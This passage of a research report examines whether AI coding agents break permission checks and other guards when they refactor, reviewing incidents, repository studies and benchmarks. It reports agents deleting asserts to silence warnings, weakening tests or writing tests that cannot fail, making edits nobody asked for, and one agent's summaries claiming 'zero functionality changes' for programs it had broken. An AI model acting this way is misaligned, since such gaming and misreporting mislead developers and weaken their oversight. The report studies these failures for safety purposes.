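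The weak keys looked and worked like normal keys, so no ordinary test failed. The faulty version went out in September 2006, and Debian announced the problem in May 2008. Users of Debian and related systems such as Ubuntu then had to replace their keys as well as update the software, because keys made with the faulty version stayed guessable wherever they were installed.

The developer removed a line to clear a tool's warning, even after asking the experts. An agent might delete an assert for a similar reason, although this change was not strictly a refactor, and a random number generator does not block actions as enforcement code does.

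Apple's case, known as "goto fail", involved a real guard. When a phone or computer opens a secure connection, it checks a signature to confirm that it is talking to the right server. In outline, Apple's code for this looked as follows:

```c
    if ((err = hash_parameters()) != 0)
        goto fail;
        goto fail;
    err = verify_signature();
fail:
    return err;
```

The `if` controls only the first `goto fail`. Despite its indentation, the second one always runs, and it jumps past the signature check to the end of the function. Because `err` is still 0, meaning no error, the function reports success for a signature it never checked. Someone on the same wireless network could impersonate a bank's website. Apple released the first fixes in February 2014.

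The extra line leaves the complexity score unchanged, and only a test that presents a bad signature would catch it. Apple didn't explain how the line got there, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it came from a refactor, a bad merge or a typing error. The fault resembles the one at sketch.dev, since in both cases every condition was intact and a single jump statement was wrong.

### Which incidents become public

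Georgia Tech's SSLab has tried to collect AI-related flaws systematically in its *Vibe Security Radar*. By March 24, 2026, it had linked 78 published vulnerabilities to AI-written code, out of 46,831 security advisories from the preceding eleven months. It rated 43 of the 78 high or critical.

Several reported incidents are failures of enforcement code. OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can command through chat apps, can be set to accept commands only from senders on an approved list. In two versions, one chat plugin accepted commands from everyone instead of no one when the list was empty. This mistake is easy to make. In Python, for example, the check `if approved and sender not in approved: refuse()` works for any list with a name on it, but an empty list counts as false, so the refusal is skipped.

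The tracker doesn't record whether a change was meant as a refactor. The OpenClaw advisory lists only two affected versions, which is equally consistent with a refactor that broke a working plugin and with a new plugin.

The tracker's method is also poorly suited to finding lost guards. According to Georgia Tech SSLab, the tracker starts from the commit that fixed a flaw and uses `git blame` to find who introduced the faulty code. It then looks for signs of an AI tool, such as a co-author line, and has a language model check the result. This works when a line is wrong, but if the flaw is a deleted guard and the fix simply puts it back, there is no faulty line for `git blame` to trace. The language model may find some of these deletions in the project's history. The method also needs a fix to start from, and only 24% of the advisories came with one.

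The method also depends on people leaving the AI tool's signature in place. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, said in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* (2026) that the count, then 74, was a lower bound and not a ratio. OpenClaw had more than 300 advisories and appeared to be largely AI-written, but most of the traces were gone, so the team could confirm only about 20 cases. The Linux patch carried no trace, and its origin became public only because Levin mentioned it in a talk.

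Companies also choose what to publish. Everyone who used sketch.dev could see that it was down, so the company had a reason to explain the outage. A firm that finds a missing permission check in its private code before anyone exploits it can restore the check without telling anyone, and probably will. If nobody has tried the forbidden action, the firm may not know the check is missing. Public reports are therefore likely to overrepresent crashes relative to failures to block forbidden actions.

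Reporting is also somewhat biased toward blaming AI. Security firms sell protection against AI mistakes, and a flaw blamed on AI gets more attention than one blamed on an engineer, as the first version of the Snowflake story did.

The sketch.dev case shows that an AI can change a program's control flow while moving code and that a human reviewer can approve the result. The error does not depend on what the code is for, so it could presumably happen in a permission check too. Incident reports can't establish how often it does, because they leave out the refactors where nothing went wrong. The lack of a confirmed case in safety enforcement code could mean either that these accidents are rare or that people seldom notice, trace and publish them.

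## What agent-written refactoring looks like in public repositories

Public repositories also contain the refactors that caused no trouble, along with the code from before each change. Four observational studies have used such repositories to describe how coding agents change code. All four take their agent-written code from the same dataset, so its quirks affect all of them.

### The AIDev dataset

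GitHub has no reliable marker for AI authorship, so Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, searched for traces that five agents leave. Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot work on branches whose names begin with `cursor/`, `codex/` and `copilot/`. Devin opens pull requests from its own bot account, and Claude Code adds the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude". They found 456,535 pull requests up to June 22, 2025.

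*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) extended the collection to 932,791 pull requests, with a cutoff of August 1, 2025. The dataset also includes the code changes, comments and reviews for 33,596 pull requests from repositories with more than 100 GitHub stars. A language model labeled each of these pull requests by purpose, such as new feature, bug fix or refactor.

The agents in AIDev therefore date from mid-2025. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the percentages below may not hold for current ones. Codex also accounts for 90% of the pull requests in the first version, so any average over the full dataset mostly reflects Codex.

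Code can be mislabeled when comparisons with humans rely on these traces. In the first version, Li and colleagues built the comparison group from pull requests that showed no sign of an agent, taken from the same popular repositories, so code that a developer pasted from a chatbot counted as human. Code attributed to an agent may also be partly human, since a developer may heavily edit an agent's draft before it is merged.

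The model assigned purpose labels using only titles and descriptions, so a "refactor" in AIDev is a change that somebody described as a refactor, whatever it did to the program. This definition suits the question in this report because whether a change counts as a behavior-changing refactor also depends on its stated purpose.

### Mostly renames and tidying

The largest of the four studies, *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025), covers Java. It used RefactoringMiner, a tool that compares the code before and after a commit and recognizes 103 kinds of restructuring, such as renaming a method or moving part of a function into a new function. The tool found 51,412 of these operations in agents' commits across 12,256 pull requests, 94.3% of which came from Codex.

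Horikawa and colleagues analyzed what agents refactor and why, using the 3,907 commits whose messages mentioned refactoring. The two most common operations were renaming a variable (7.6%) and changing a variable's type (6.8%). Slightly over half of all operations changed only the outside of a class or function, such as its name or parameters. Another 27.6% changed only code inside function bodies, compared with 24.4% in an earlier study of human refactoring. A language model classified the purpose of the commits as maintainability in 52.5% of cases and readability in 28.1%.

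Changing a variable's type, the second most common operation on the list, can break a guard, though renaming a variable rarely does. In Java, an `Integer` variable can be null, while an `int` always holds a number. If an agent changes a speed reading from `Integer` to `int`, a missing reading has to become some number, and a careless conversion could make it 0, which would repeat the fault from `permit`.

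The measured benefits were small. Refactorings that changed both a function's signature and its body helped most, reducing class length by a median of about 15 lines and the combined complexity of the class's functions by a median of about 2 points. Edits confined to function bodies made functions slightly shorter but raised their cyclomatic complexity by 0.08. The median change in the number of code smells per commit was zero.

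Almukhtar and colleagues got a similar result for Python with PyQu, a classifier that uses code metrics to determine whether a commit improved the software. Across 747 commits from refactoring pull requests, it detected better maintainability in 14.9% and better modularity in 9.5%. Both studies' metrics understate the benefit of a well-chosen name, so the real benefit is probably larger than measured.

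### Refactoring inside other work

Commits whose messages did not mention refactoring contained 36.6% of the operations that RefactoringMiner found (an earlier version of the paper gave 53.9%). Agents often rearrange the surrounding code when they add a feature or fix a bug.

In enforcement code, refactoring included in a pull request for something else may be more worrying than refactoring labeled as such. Suppose a pull request called "Add CSV export" also condenses the permission check next to the new function. A reviewer will probably test the export and has little reason to compare the old and new versions of the check. A team that gives extra scrutiny to pull requests labeled "refactor" would miss this one. Horikawa and colleagues recommend telling agents to avoid cleanup that nobody asked for and to put necessary cleanup in separate commits. They also want agents to report which callers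 a refactor affects, which tests they ran and what those tests don't cover.

The 36.6% is an estimate because it depends on keywords in commit messages, and developers can describe a refactor without using the keywords. The keywords can also match commits that aren't refactors. A language model classified the 3,907 commits labeled as refactoring by purpose and judged 446 of them, or 11.4%, to be bug fixes. Bug fixes are supposed to change behavior, so comparing the code before and after every labeled commit would turn up some intentional differences.

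Horikawa and colleagues did not examine whether the agents had refactored correctly. RefactoringMiner identifies an extracted function by its resemblance to the old code and doesn't run either version. If an agent moved ten lines into a new function and dropped one condition, the tool would probably still record an ordinary extraction.

### Changed interfaces

*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with humans on one type of damage, breaking changes, in Python projects in AIDev. A breaking change alters a program's public interface in a way that can stop other code from working, such as removing a function or renaming a parameter. The unit of comparison is the patch, meaning the changes to one file in one commit.

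Their tool reconstructs the code before and after each patch, parses both versions and looks for 17 patterns. It flagged 805 of 23,333 agent patches (3.45%) and 2,733 of 36,991 human ones (7.40%). When Ferdous and colleagues broke the results down by purpose, agents did better on features and bug fixes but worse on refactoring and chores (routine upkeep):

| Purpose of the pull request | Agent patches flagged | Human patches flagged |
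|---|---|---|
| New feature | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fix | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chore | 9.35% | 4.95% |

The tool checks only syntax, so the agents' higher rate in the refactoring row is not direct evidence that they are worse than people at preserving behavior. If an agent renames `permit` to `may_move` and updates every caller, the tool can flag the change even though the program works as before. If the agent keeps the name and parameters but replaces the body with the faulty line containing `speed or 0`, the tool reports nothing. Renaming is also a normal part of refactoring. The higher rate could mean that agents rename more functions, or that people more often label small internal cleanups as refactoring.

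Two of the researchers checked 94 flagged patches by hand, and one confirmed 90 of them and the other 88. The tool therefore rarely flags a patch that doesn't fit its patterns. The check covered only flagged patches, so it gives no estimate of how many breaking changes the tool missed.

The human pull requests were also much larger, with about 36 patches each compared with about five for the agents. All 2,733 flagged human patches came from at most 300 pull requests, so each affected human pull request had at least nine flagged patches on average, compared with about one and a half for the agents. A few sweeping redesigns could have raised the human rate, and could just as easily have distorted the rate for any single purpose, such as refactoring. Ferdous and colleagues report no statistical test of the difference for refactoring. I would treat 6.72% against 4.36% as a reason to look more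 closely at agents' refactoring.

 

A broken interface is also fairly easy to notice, because in Python, passing a function an argument it no longer accepts raises an error that somebody usually sees. In enforcement code, the effect depends on whether the caller treats that error as a refusal. If the caller fails open, renaming a parameter could disable the check.

Ferdous and colleagues also describe a "Confidence Trap". They sorted the agents' patches by a confidence score and found flagged changes at every common level, with rates of 3.94% at a score of 8, 3.96% at 9 and 3.16% at the maximum of 10. They conclude that a confident agent can still break things. But they don't explain where the scores come from. Li and colleagues list no self-ratings by agents in AIDev, though they do list purpose labels that a language model assigned to pull requests. The scores may therefore measure how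 sure that model was of a label, such as "bug fix", rather than how much the agent trusted its own code.

### Security warnings that appear and disappear

A security linter examines the content of a check more closely than an interface comparison does. Almukhtar and colleagues ran the linter Bandit on 2,528 Python files before and after agents changed them in 438 pull requests labeled as refactoring. Codex wrote 321 of those pull requests. The number of security warnings rose in 119 files (4.7%), fell in 89, and stayed the same in the other 92%.

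The 4.7% figure is the share of files in which a refactor introduced new Bandit warnings, which is different from the share it made less safe. The most common new warning, with 491 occurrences, was for using an assert, followed by weak random numbers with 260. Adding `assert logged_in` therefore counts as a new problem, and deleting it counts as an improvement, even though the deletion can remove a working login check. The count also misses the removal of guards written as ordinary `if` statements, which triggers no warning. Almukhtar and colleagues had no human comparison group, so their figures don't show whether 4.7% is high.

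Researchers read the code in 100 cases where a commit had removed an especially large number of warnings, 70 for code quality and 30 for security, to work out how the warnings had gone away. The most common operation was simply removing code, which happened 42 times. Agents deleted asserts 16 times and replaced them with a proper runtime check only 4 times.

The researchers chose the commits with the biggest drops in warnings, so these numbers don't measure how often agents delete checks. Suppose 40 of the study's 870 commits had each deleted a whole module, along with hundreds of warnings, and the other 830 had each fixed one or two. All 40 would be among the 100 biggest drops, so deletion would account for 40% of the sample but less than 5% of the commits. The researchers state that they wanted to find the main ways warnings disappear and were not estimating frequencies.

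Many of the deletions may have been harmless. Programmers often write an assert only to tell a type checker that a value isn't `None` when earlier code has already ensured this, and deleting that assert leaves the program just as safe. Some of the removed code may also have been dead code, which no other part of the program called. Almukhtar and colleagues note that a deletion could be a legitimate cleanup or a shortcut to get rid of warnings, but they don't say which cases are which. The 16 deleted asserts therefore show that agents clear this warning by deletion in real projects, but not that any of the asserts was protecting something.

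### Tables and extracted functions

One of the cases closely resembles the lookup table in the transfer-limit example. A program chose what to do with a long chain of conditions, one for each possible action. An agent replaced the chain with a table called `POLICY_MAP`. In simplified form, with invented action names, the change looks like this:

```python
# before
if action == "report":
    return await report(obs)
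elif action == "trade":
    return await trade(obs)
# ... and so on

# after
handler = POLICY_MAP.get(action)
if handler:
    return await handler(obs)
```

The rewrite cleared warnings about too many branches, too many return statements and unnecessary `elif`s. It also handles unknown actions sensibly, because `if handler` keeps the program from calling a function that doesn't exist. Almukhtar and colleagues present the rewrite as a maintainability improvement and report no fault in it.

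The same rewrite is riskier when the branches contain guards. If one branch had been `elif action == "trade" and approved`, a table keyed only by the action's name could not check `approved`. The agent would have to move that check into the function that carries out the trade, and a test suite in which every trade is approved would pass even if the agent left the check out.

Another way to clear a complexity warning is to extract part of a large function into smaller ones. Almukhtar and colleagues point out that this may only spread the complexity across functions, so that the warning disappears from the original function while the program makes as many decisions as before. Horikawa and colleagues found the same limitation in their own measurements. Extracting a subclass removed a median of 87.5 lines from the original class, but some of them moved to the new class, and the researchers did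 not calculate project-wide totals.

Spreading decisions out can be a real improvement, as it was in the version of `permit` with separate functions for speed and door. But extraction can break a guard that leaves a function early. Suppose a function that deletes files begins with `if user != file.owner: return`, and an agent moves that line into a helper:

```python
def check_owner(user, file):
    if user != file.owner:
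        return

def delete_file(user, file):
    check_owner(user, file)
    file.delete()
```

The `return` used to end the whole operation, but now it ends only `check_owner`, so `delete_file` deletes the file for anybody. The condition is unchanged, and `delete_file` has one fewer branch, which improves its complexity score. To keep the old behavior, the helper would have to raise an error or return a value that `delete_file` acts on. This example is invented, and Almukhtar and colleagues report no such case among the five extractions in their sample.

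### Code that hides its failures

The studies by Horikawa, Ferdous and Almukhtar examine code changes, whereas Parris examined whole files for signs that a program conceals its own failures. One pattern is a function that catches the error when a record fails to save and still reports "ok". By Parris's count, files attributed to AI had 1.8 times as many high-severity findings as human files. Whether this difference is real depends on how the scanner rates severity and which files Parris compared.

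The scanner assigns severity by rule. When Parris used it on six company systems, seven of its checks produced only high-severity findings. One of the seven looks for flags that switch off a safeguard. It would presumably give the same rating to a flag that disables a spelling check as to one that disables a bank's fraud check. It might also report the supervisor's `override` in `permit`, which is there on purpose. Parris acknowledges that the ratings are heuristic and that some reported patterns are intentional.

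The largest gap between AI and human files was in exception handling, which determines whether a check is fail-open or fail-closed. AI files had 263 failures there and human files had 185. Human files did worse on unsupervised background tasks (96 against 80), and three other checks came out about even. These mixed results make the exception-handling finding more credible, because a scanner biased against AI-written code would be expected to rate AI files worse on every check.

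The choice of files is a bigger weakness. Parris matched them by language and size, but not by what the software does. A program that connects to databases and remote servers has many more errors to catch than one that formats text, so a different mix of projects could produce the gap even if AI and people write code the same way. Parris also allowed at most four human files from any one repository, while the AI files averaged seven per repository, so a few careless projects could affect the AI results more than the human ones. And the scanner doesn't identify who wrote each line. If an agent edited an old file, an error handler that a person wrote years earlier could count against the AI.

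The results depended heavily on the sample. In an earlier pilot with 300 files on each side, the AI files had only 1.32 times as many high-severity findings as the human files, and the rates in Python were about equal, at 0.11 per AI file and 0.12 per human file. In the larger comparison, the human rate for Python was nearly the same, at 0.129, but the AI rate rose to 0.293. Parris credits the clearer result to better human controls, but for Python almost all of the change came from the AI files, which Parris took from AIDev both times.

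None of the scans tests Parris's explanation that training on human ratings teaches models to hide failures. Models could also have learned the habit from public code, which is full of careless error handlers, or a developer may have asked the agent to stop a program from crashing. An agent trained on automated tests could learn it without human ratings if swallowing an error made a test pass. Parris proposes a suitable test, giving a model the same programming tasks before and after training on human feedback and comparing the code.

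As further evidence, Parris notes that the scanner failed three of the files on 22 checks, while a language model that reviewed the same files failed them on only 5 of those. Parris takes this as a sign that AI overlooks hidden failures when it reviews code as well as when it writes it. But the scanner may have raised false alarms, and without an independent human review of those 22 results, we can't tell whether the scanner or the model was wrong.

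*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares agent and human code within the same projects in a controlled experiment. The researchers removed the bodies of functions from real projects, had agents write new ones, and kept only the versions that passed the tests for the existing functionality. They then gave an agent the same follow-up task on the human code and on the agent's code, and compared how often it succeeded.

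Agents succeeded less often when they built on agent code in most combinations of model and task collection, with a largest drop of 13.1 percentage points. Patel and colleagues then analyzed the cases in which only one of the two attempts succeeded. Standard measures such as cyclomatic complexity generally did not explain the outcome. Subtle differences in how the code validated input and handled errors were the clearest predictors of failure on agent code alone.

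That fits with Parris's finding on exception handling, and it is better evidence that agents and people differ there, because both had written versions of the same functions. It doesn't show that the agents were hiding failures, since a difference in input validation could also mean stricter validation. For enforcement code, it matters more that these versions had passed the same tests, because this means that functions can pass all of a project's tests and still treat bad input differently.

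### A lost refusal that all four studies could miss

If the faulty rewrite of `permit` had been in AIDev, RefactoringMiner, run on a Java version of the code, might have recorded a small edit inside a function. Ferdous and colleagues' tool would have found the function's name and parameters unchanged. Bandit does not flag `(speed or 0) <= 100`. Parris's scanner might have flagged the 0 as a fallback, which it always rates as low severity, but it reads only one version of a file and so can't detect that the previous version refused instead.

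None of the four studies separates enforcement code from other code, either. To find out how often agents weaken guards, researchers would have to pick out the refactoring pull requests that touch permission checks, limits and interlocks, then test the code before and after each change on inputs that the old version refused. They could start with AIDev, which holds the code changes for more than 33,000 pull requests. The current public record can show that agents often rearrange code and sometimes delete checks, but not how often a refactored guard accepts inputs it used to refuse.

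## How often models change behavior in controlled tests

Researchers can measure how often a model's refactoring changes a program's behavior by running the original and refactored versions and counting how often they differ. The repository studies couldn't produce such a rate. However, the experiments used programming exercises and general open-source projects rather than safety enforcement code, and those with the newest agents counted broken tests instead of comparing behavior directly.

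### Changed behavior in small programs

*A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) comes closest to measuring how often a refactor changes behavior. The researchers had six models rewrite each of 364 small Python programs, drawn from three standard collections of programming exercises, once to make it faster and once to make it simpler. Of the 4,368 rewrites, they discarded those that failed to compile or ran out of time. They ran the remaining 3,538 and the original programs on the same automatically generated inputs, one or two thousand for each rewrite. A rewrite counted as changing behavior if even one output differed from the original's.

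Of the 3,538 rewrites, 933 (26%) behaved differently from the original program. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the lowest rate, at 19%, and Mistral's Codestral had the highest, at 35%. The models had been instructed to return the program unchanged if they couldn't rewrite it safely.

Across the six models, simplifying a program and speeding it up each changed its behavior about 26% of the time, even though simplifying usually takes smaller edits. GPT-4o, however, changed behavior less often when simplifying. In HumanEval, a collection of short functions, it changed the behavior of 9% of the functions it simplified and 20% of those it sped up, and the other two collections showed a gap in the same direction. Olmo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had the opposite pattern.

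The exercises come with their own tests, and 202 of the 933 faulty rewrites (22%) passed all of them. An agent that stops when the tests pass would have accepted those 202, which make up 5.7% of all the rewrites Dristi and Dwyer analyzed. Having more tests didn't help much. Tests missed 22.4% of the faulty rewrites in the collection with about 21 tests per exercise, and 21.7% in the one with three. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of the extra tests cover the same paths through the program. The programs in the collection with more tests are also more complex, so their faults may be harder to find.

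These models are old or small by current standards. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and the other five are open models with 13 to 32 billion parameters. Each model got one prompt and, unlike an agent with tools, couldn't run the code, read a failing test or try again. An agent with the same tests could have fixed many of the 731 rewrites that failed them, but it would have had no warning about the 202 that passed.

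The generated inputs also followed rules about what each program expects, such as the type of each argument, so Dristi and Dwyer would have counted a rewrite as equivalent if it behaved differently only on malformed input. They would have caught the fault in `permit` only if their rules had allowed a missing speed.

### One model with and without an agent

Borg and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, on contest programs, both alone and inside the agent Claude Code. The model alone broke 14.6% of 1,000 programs when it refactored each one in response to a single prompt. Claude Code, using the same model, broke 4.5% of the same programs.

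Claude Code broke fewer programs than Sonnet on its own, mostly because it changed less. It couldn't run tests to find and correct its mistakes, because Borg and colleagues had turned off its access to the command line. Sonnet raised the CodeHealth score of 597 programs without failing a test, while Claude Code did so for 220. Sonnet broke about one program for every four it improved, and Claude Code broke about one for every five.

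Borg and colleagues think Anthropic probably made Claude Code cautious on purpose. They also gave it up to 400 files in one batch, which may have contributed to its caution. Claude Code was less careful in its summaries than in its edits, promising "zero functionality changes" although it had sometimes broken a program.

This caution protects a guard only if the agent is allowed to leave the guard unchanged, and a required score like Richardson's rules that out.

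### Refactoring in real projects

In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) gave newer agents 70 refactoring tasks in open-source projects. They ran each project's tests before and after the change, added hidden tests for the task, and checked that the agent hadn't modified any test files. A language model then graded the result against a list of requirements, such as removing the old code. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code had the highest full score, 48.6%.

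On tests alone, every model would have passed 60–80% of the tasks. Some of the hidden tests check new behavior that the task asked for, so the 20–40% failure rate is not the share of refactors that changed existing behavior. For example, one task in k6, a tool for testing how much traffic a website can take, called for a function that runs a piece of code once and returns the saved result on later calls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote one that reran the code on every call, and failed the hidden test in all three attempts.

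Models scored even lower on *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 170 large refactorings in seven programming languages. On average, the original developers changed 11.5 source files per task, and one task covers 244 files of NASA's flight software framework, F Prime. The best of the six models, GPT-5.2, completed 41.2% of the tasks, but only 21.8% when run with simpler agent software.

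Shi and colleagues found that most failures were incomplete refactors. The agents often edited the central files correctly but missed other places that needed the same change. So the other 58.8% is not a rate of changed behavior, though an unfinished refactor can still disable a guard. Suppose an agent changes `permit` to return a reason along with its answer:

```python
return (False, "door open")     # used to be: return False
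```

One part of the machine's software still contains `if permit(speed, door_open, override): move()`. Python treats the pair that `permit` now returns as true even when its first value is False, so this code moves the machine every time it calls `permit`. A test of `permit` alone would still show the correct refusal.

### Broken tests across model generations

Two benchmarks measure how often agents break tests that used to pass, and both include several versions of the same models. Most of their tasks are feature requests, but the results still indicate how well agents preserve behavior they weren't asked to change.

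*TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) tested coding agents on 199 tasks in Scorch, a framework for computing with large arrays of numbers. Claude Opus 4.6 broke at least one existing test in 27% of its patches, and its successor, Opus 4.7, did so in 16%. The rates calculated from the published failure counts are about 28% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and 45% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents were told not to run the test suite, so these figures largely show how often a first draft breaks something. In ordinary use, an agent would see many of those failures and fix them.

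Only five of the 199 tasks were refactors, too few to compare models. Opus 4.7 solved three of them, Opus 4.6 solved two, and the much weaker Qwen3 solved four.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, by Amazon researchers Cuadron and Gupta (2026), tests newer models on 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, built from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent handles each request in a fresh conversation, starting from the code left by the previous one. After every request, hidden tests check both the new behavior and everything that worked before. The agent can write and run its own tests, but it isn't told the results of the hidden ones.

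Cuadron and Gupta ran ten models through each chain eight times. The table shows the trends from both benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it counts | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and Kjolstad | Patches that broke an existing test | Claude Opus 4.6: 27% | Claude Opus 4.7: 16% |
| Cuadron and Gupta | Chains in which a passing test broke | Claude Opus 4.8: 42.4% | Claude Opus 5.5: 22.9% |
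| Cuadron and Gupta | Chains in which a passing test broke | GPT-5.6-sol: 42.2% | GPT-6.1-sol: 37.8% |

The share of chains in which a model breaks a test is falling, but much faster for Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's. It fell by about 40% from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, and by 46% from Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, to Opus 5.5, released in September. Opus 5, released between those two, was at 28.1%. From GPT-5.6-sol to GPT-6.1-sol, the rate fell by only 10%, which could be chance. OpenAI's larger GPT-6 Astra was at 35.1%. Newer models aren't always better, since Claude Fable 5 came out after Opus 4.8 and still broke a test in 40.5% of chains.

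The two benchmarks' percentages aren't comparable, because an agent has 20 chances to break something in each chain. If the risk was the same at every request, Opus 4.8 broke a passing test on about 2.7% of requests and Opus 5.5 on about 1.3%, which is still enough to break a test in more than one chain in five.

Memorization may also explain part of Anthropic's improvement. Three of its models, including Opus 5.5, could reproduce 14–19% of sampled code changes from these projects almost word for word. Cuadron and Gupta found no sign that this helped the models complete chains, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule it out.

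There is less evidence of a trend in refactoring itself. Raghavendra and colleagues tested successive versions of Claude Opus on 30 refactoring tasks, and every release from 4.1 (August 2025) to 4.7 (April 2026) scored higher than the one before. Their score also measures thoroughness, so the gain could come from more complete refactors as well as safer ones. None of these benchmarks repeats Dristi and Dwyer's comparison with a current model, so it is unclear how much current models improve on the 19% they reported for GPT-4o.

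### What the agents broke, and why

Cuadron and Gupta had a language model label the causes of failure. Breaking existing behavior was the most common cause of a chain's first failure, at 44%. In the test results, however, agents more often failed the new request first (49–62% of the chains that had a failure, depending on the model) than broke a passing test first (31–45%). Both can be true because the labels divide failed requests among several causes, such as missing features and wrong logic. The labels are also rough, since two models chose the same label only 55% of the time in an earlier check.

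In 1,111 of the 1,251 cases in which an agent broke a previously passing test, the test covered behavior the agent had added earlier in the same chain. The agent had no memory of writing that code and couldn't see the tests for it. In one chain, GPT-5.6-sol checked the project's history to see whether it had to keep some functions compatible. It found that they were new in the latest commit, concluded there was nothing to preserve, and redesigned them, after which two hidden tests failed.

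An agent could easily reason about a guard in the same way. If one session adds a permission check and another refactors the file the next day, the check looks new, has no visible users, and may have no test. A comment explaining why the check exists might help, but Cuadron and Gupta didn't test that.

A vague error message can make agents more likely to break tests. In another run of the experiment, Cuadron and Gupta told the agents when a request had failed verification, without saying what was wrong, and gave them one chance to repair the code. Models completed 1 to 22 percentage points more chains, but the share of chains with a broken test rose by 3 to 9 points.

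### Edits that the code didn't need

Agents sometimes change far more code than they were asked to. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to delete three lines of unused code and made 16,881 lines of changes across 89 files.

Tian and colleagues examined 3,691 patches that agents wrote for 128 bug reports and feature requests in Java projects. None of these issues included a request for refactoring, but about 21% of the agents' patches contained some, compared with 37% of the patches that human developers wrote for the same issues. The agents used models from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

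Patches with unrequested refactoring were less likely to compile, but they were about as likely as others to resolve the issue after accounting for other factors. This is only a correlation, and difficult issues may lead to both more refactoring and more errors. Tian and colleagues then built a tool that removes or repairs doubtful refactorings, and the share of patches that compiled rose from 19% to 38%. This suggests the refactorings caused some of the failures, although the tool could also have fixed unrelated mistakes. A patch that doesn't compile can't run, so it can't disable a guard unnoticed.

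A model can also damage code by looking for faults that aren't there. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, repeatedly asked two small models to find and fix bugs in C++ contest programs, many of which were already correct. The models had no tests to run and no record of their earlier edits. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke a correct program in 29% of steps when it could replace only one passage at a time, and in 17% when it could rewrite the whole file. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 42% and 10%. With more randomness in the models' output, whole-file rewrites broke a correct program in fewer than 2% of steps, while single-passage edits still broke one in about 20%.

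On some programs, the model repeatedly made and undid the same change. Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a pattern in Qwen's internal activity that corresponded to the model classifying code as buggy. When they suppressed that pattern, the model stopped editing, so it left every correct program intact but fixed none of the broken ones.

These are weak models, so the percentages don't carry over to current agents. But a linter warning puts an agent in a similar position, because it implies that something needs fixing even if the guard is complicated for a good reason. Teams that ask agents for small edits get changes that are easier to review, but in this experiment small edits did more damage than the other editing method, perhaps because the model couldn't keep the rest of the program consistent with each change.

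Cleaning up the code first offers only limited protection. Borg and colleagues tried to predict which refactors would fail from the original program's CodeHealth score, its length and how predictable its text was to the model. CodeHealth was the most useful of the three, but the predictions scored only 0.54 to 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sonnet 4.5 broke 13% of the cleaner programs and 16% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

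### When agents control the tests

An agent can get a passing result by weakening a test or writing one that can't fail. Yan and Kjolstad used two language models to check all 1,393 runs in their benchmark for weakened existing tests, new tests that can't fail, new tests that never use the requested feature, and patches that make no real change. The check flagged at most 1.5% of runs for five of the seven agents. It flagged 5.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 17.0% for Qwen3, mostly because of new tests that couldn't fail.

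These low rates are somewhat reassuring about the stronger agents, but the experiment gave them little reason to cheat. They were told not to run the test suite, so an agent that obeyed never saw a failing test that it might have changed. The audit therefore provides little evidence about whether an agent that removed a guard and saw the guard's test fail would restore the guard or edit the test. A language model also can't tell for certain whether a weak test is an attempt to cheat or just a poor test.

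Tests written in good faith can still miss faults. In another part of their benchmark, Raghavendra and colleagues asked agents to write tests, then checked them with mutation testing, which plants a fault in the code to see whether the tests fail. One function applied a user's rules to incoming email, and the planted fault replaced its whole body with `return 0`. In one test GPT-5.4 wrote, every message was already marked as read. The correct function therefore had nothing to do and also returned 0, so the test passed on both versions.

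Raghavendra and colleagues repeatedly found that agents tested what a function should do, but rarely what it should not do or what should stay unchanged. If an agent tests `permit` only with a working sensor, a safe speed and a closed door, its tests will still pass if someone replaces the function's body with `return True`.

Cuadron and Gupta found that submissions were only slightly more likely to pass the hidden tests for the current request if the agent's own tests had passed. Agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. After a passing run, 8.3% of submissions failed the hidden tests, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. The agents' tests mostly confirmed that the code did what the agent thought it should do.

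### Passing patches with security holes

In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), Bai, Waseem and colleagues asked seven agent systems, all using the small model GPT-4o-mini, to repair known vulnerabilities or write secure versions of insecure code. In 170 of 1,030 runs, they confirmed that the resulting code passed the available functional checks but was still insecure.

In one example, a program built a command from a user's input and ran it on the command line, which let an attacker add their own commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous call in place. The tests used only harmless input, so they passed.

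The 170 failures came from repair and secure code generation tasks, not refactoring. In 48.2% of them, the agent left out a protection that the task required, and in 21.2% it added an incomplete one. In the remaining 30.6%, or about 5% of all runs, the agent introduced a new vulnerability, which is the type of failure most relevant to refactoring.

The true number of insecure results could be higher. Bai and colleagues reviewed only code that a security linter or a pattern-based risk score had flagged, and neither is likely to detect the removal of an ordinary `if` statement. However, GPT-4o-mini is much weaker than current models, which probably make fewer of these mistakes.

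### How far benchmark programs resemble enforcement code

Enforcement code matters most when the input is malformed or something else has gone wrong. But the inputs to a programming exercise follow stated rules, and the exercise usually has no database that can fail, no log to keep and no user to turn away. Dristi and Dwyer compared outputs, so they wouldn't have noticed a missing audit record, and their programs gave them little chance to see an error handler change from fail-closed to fail-open.

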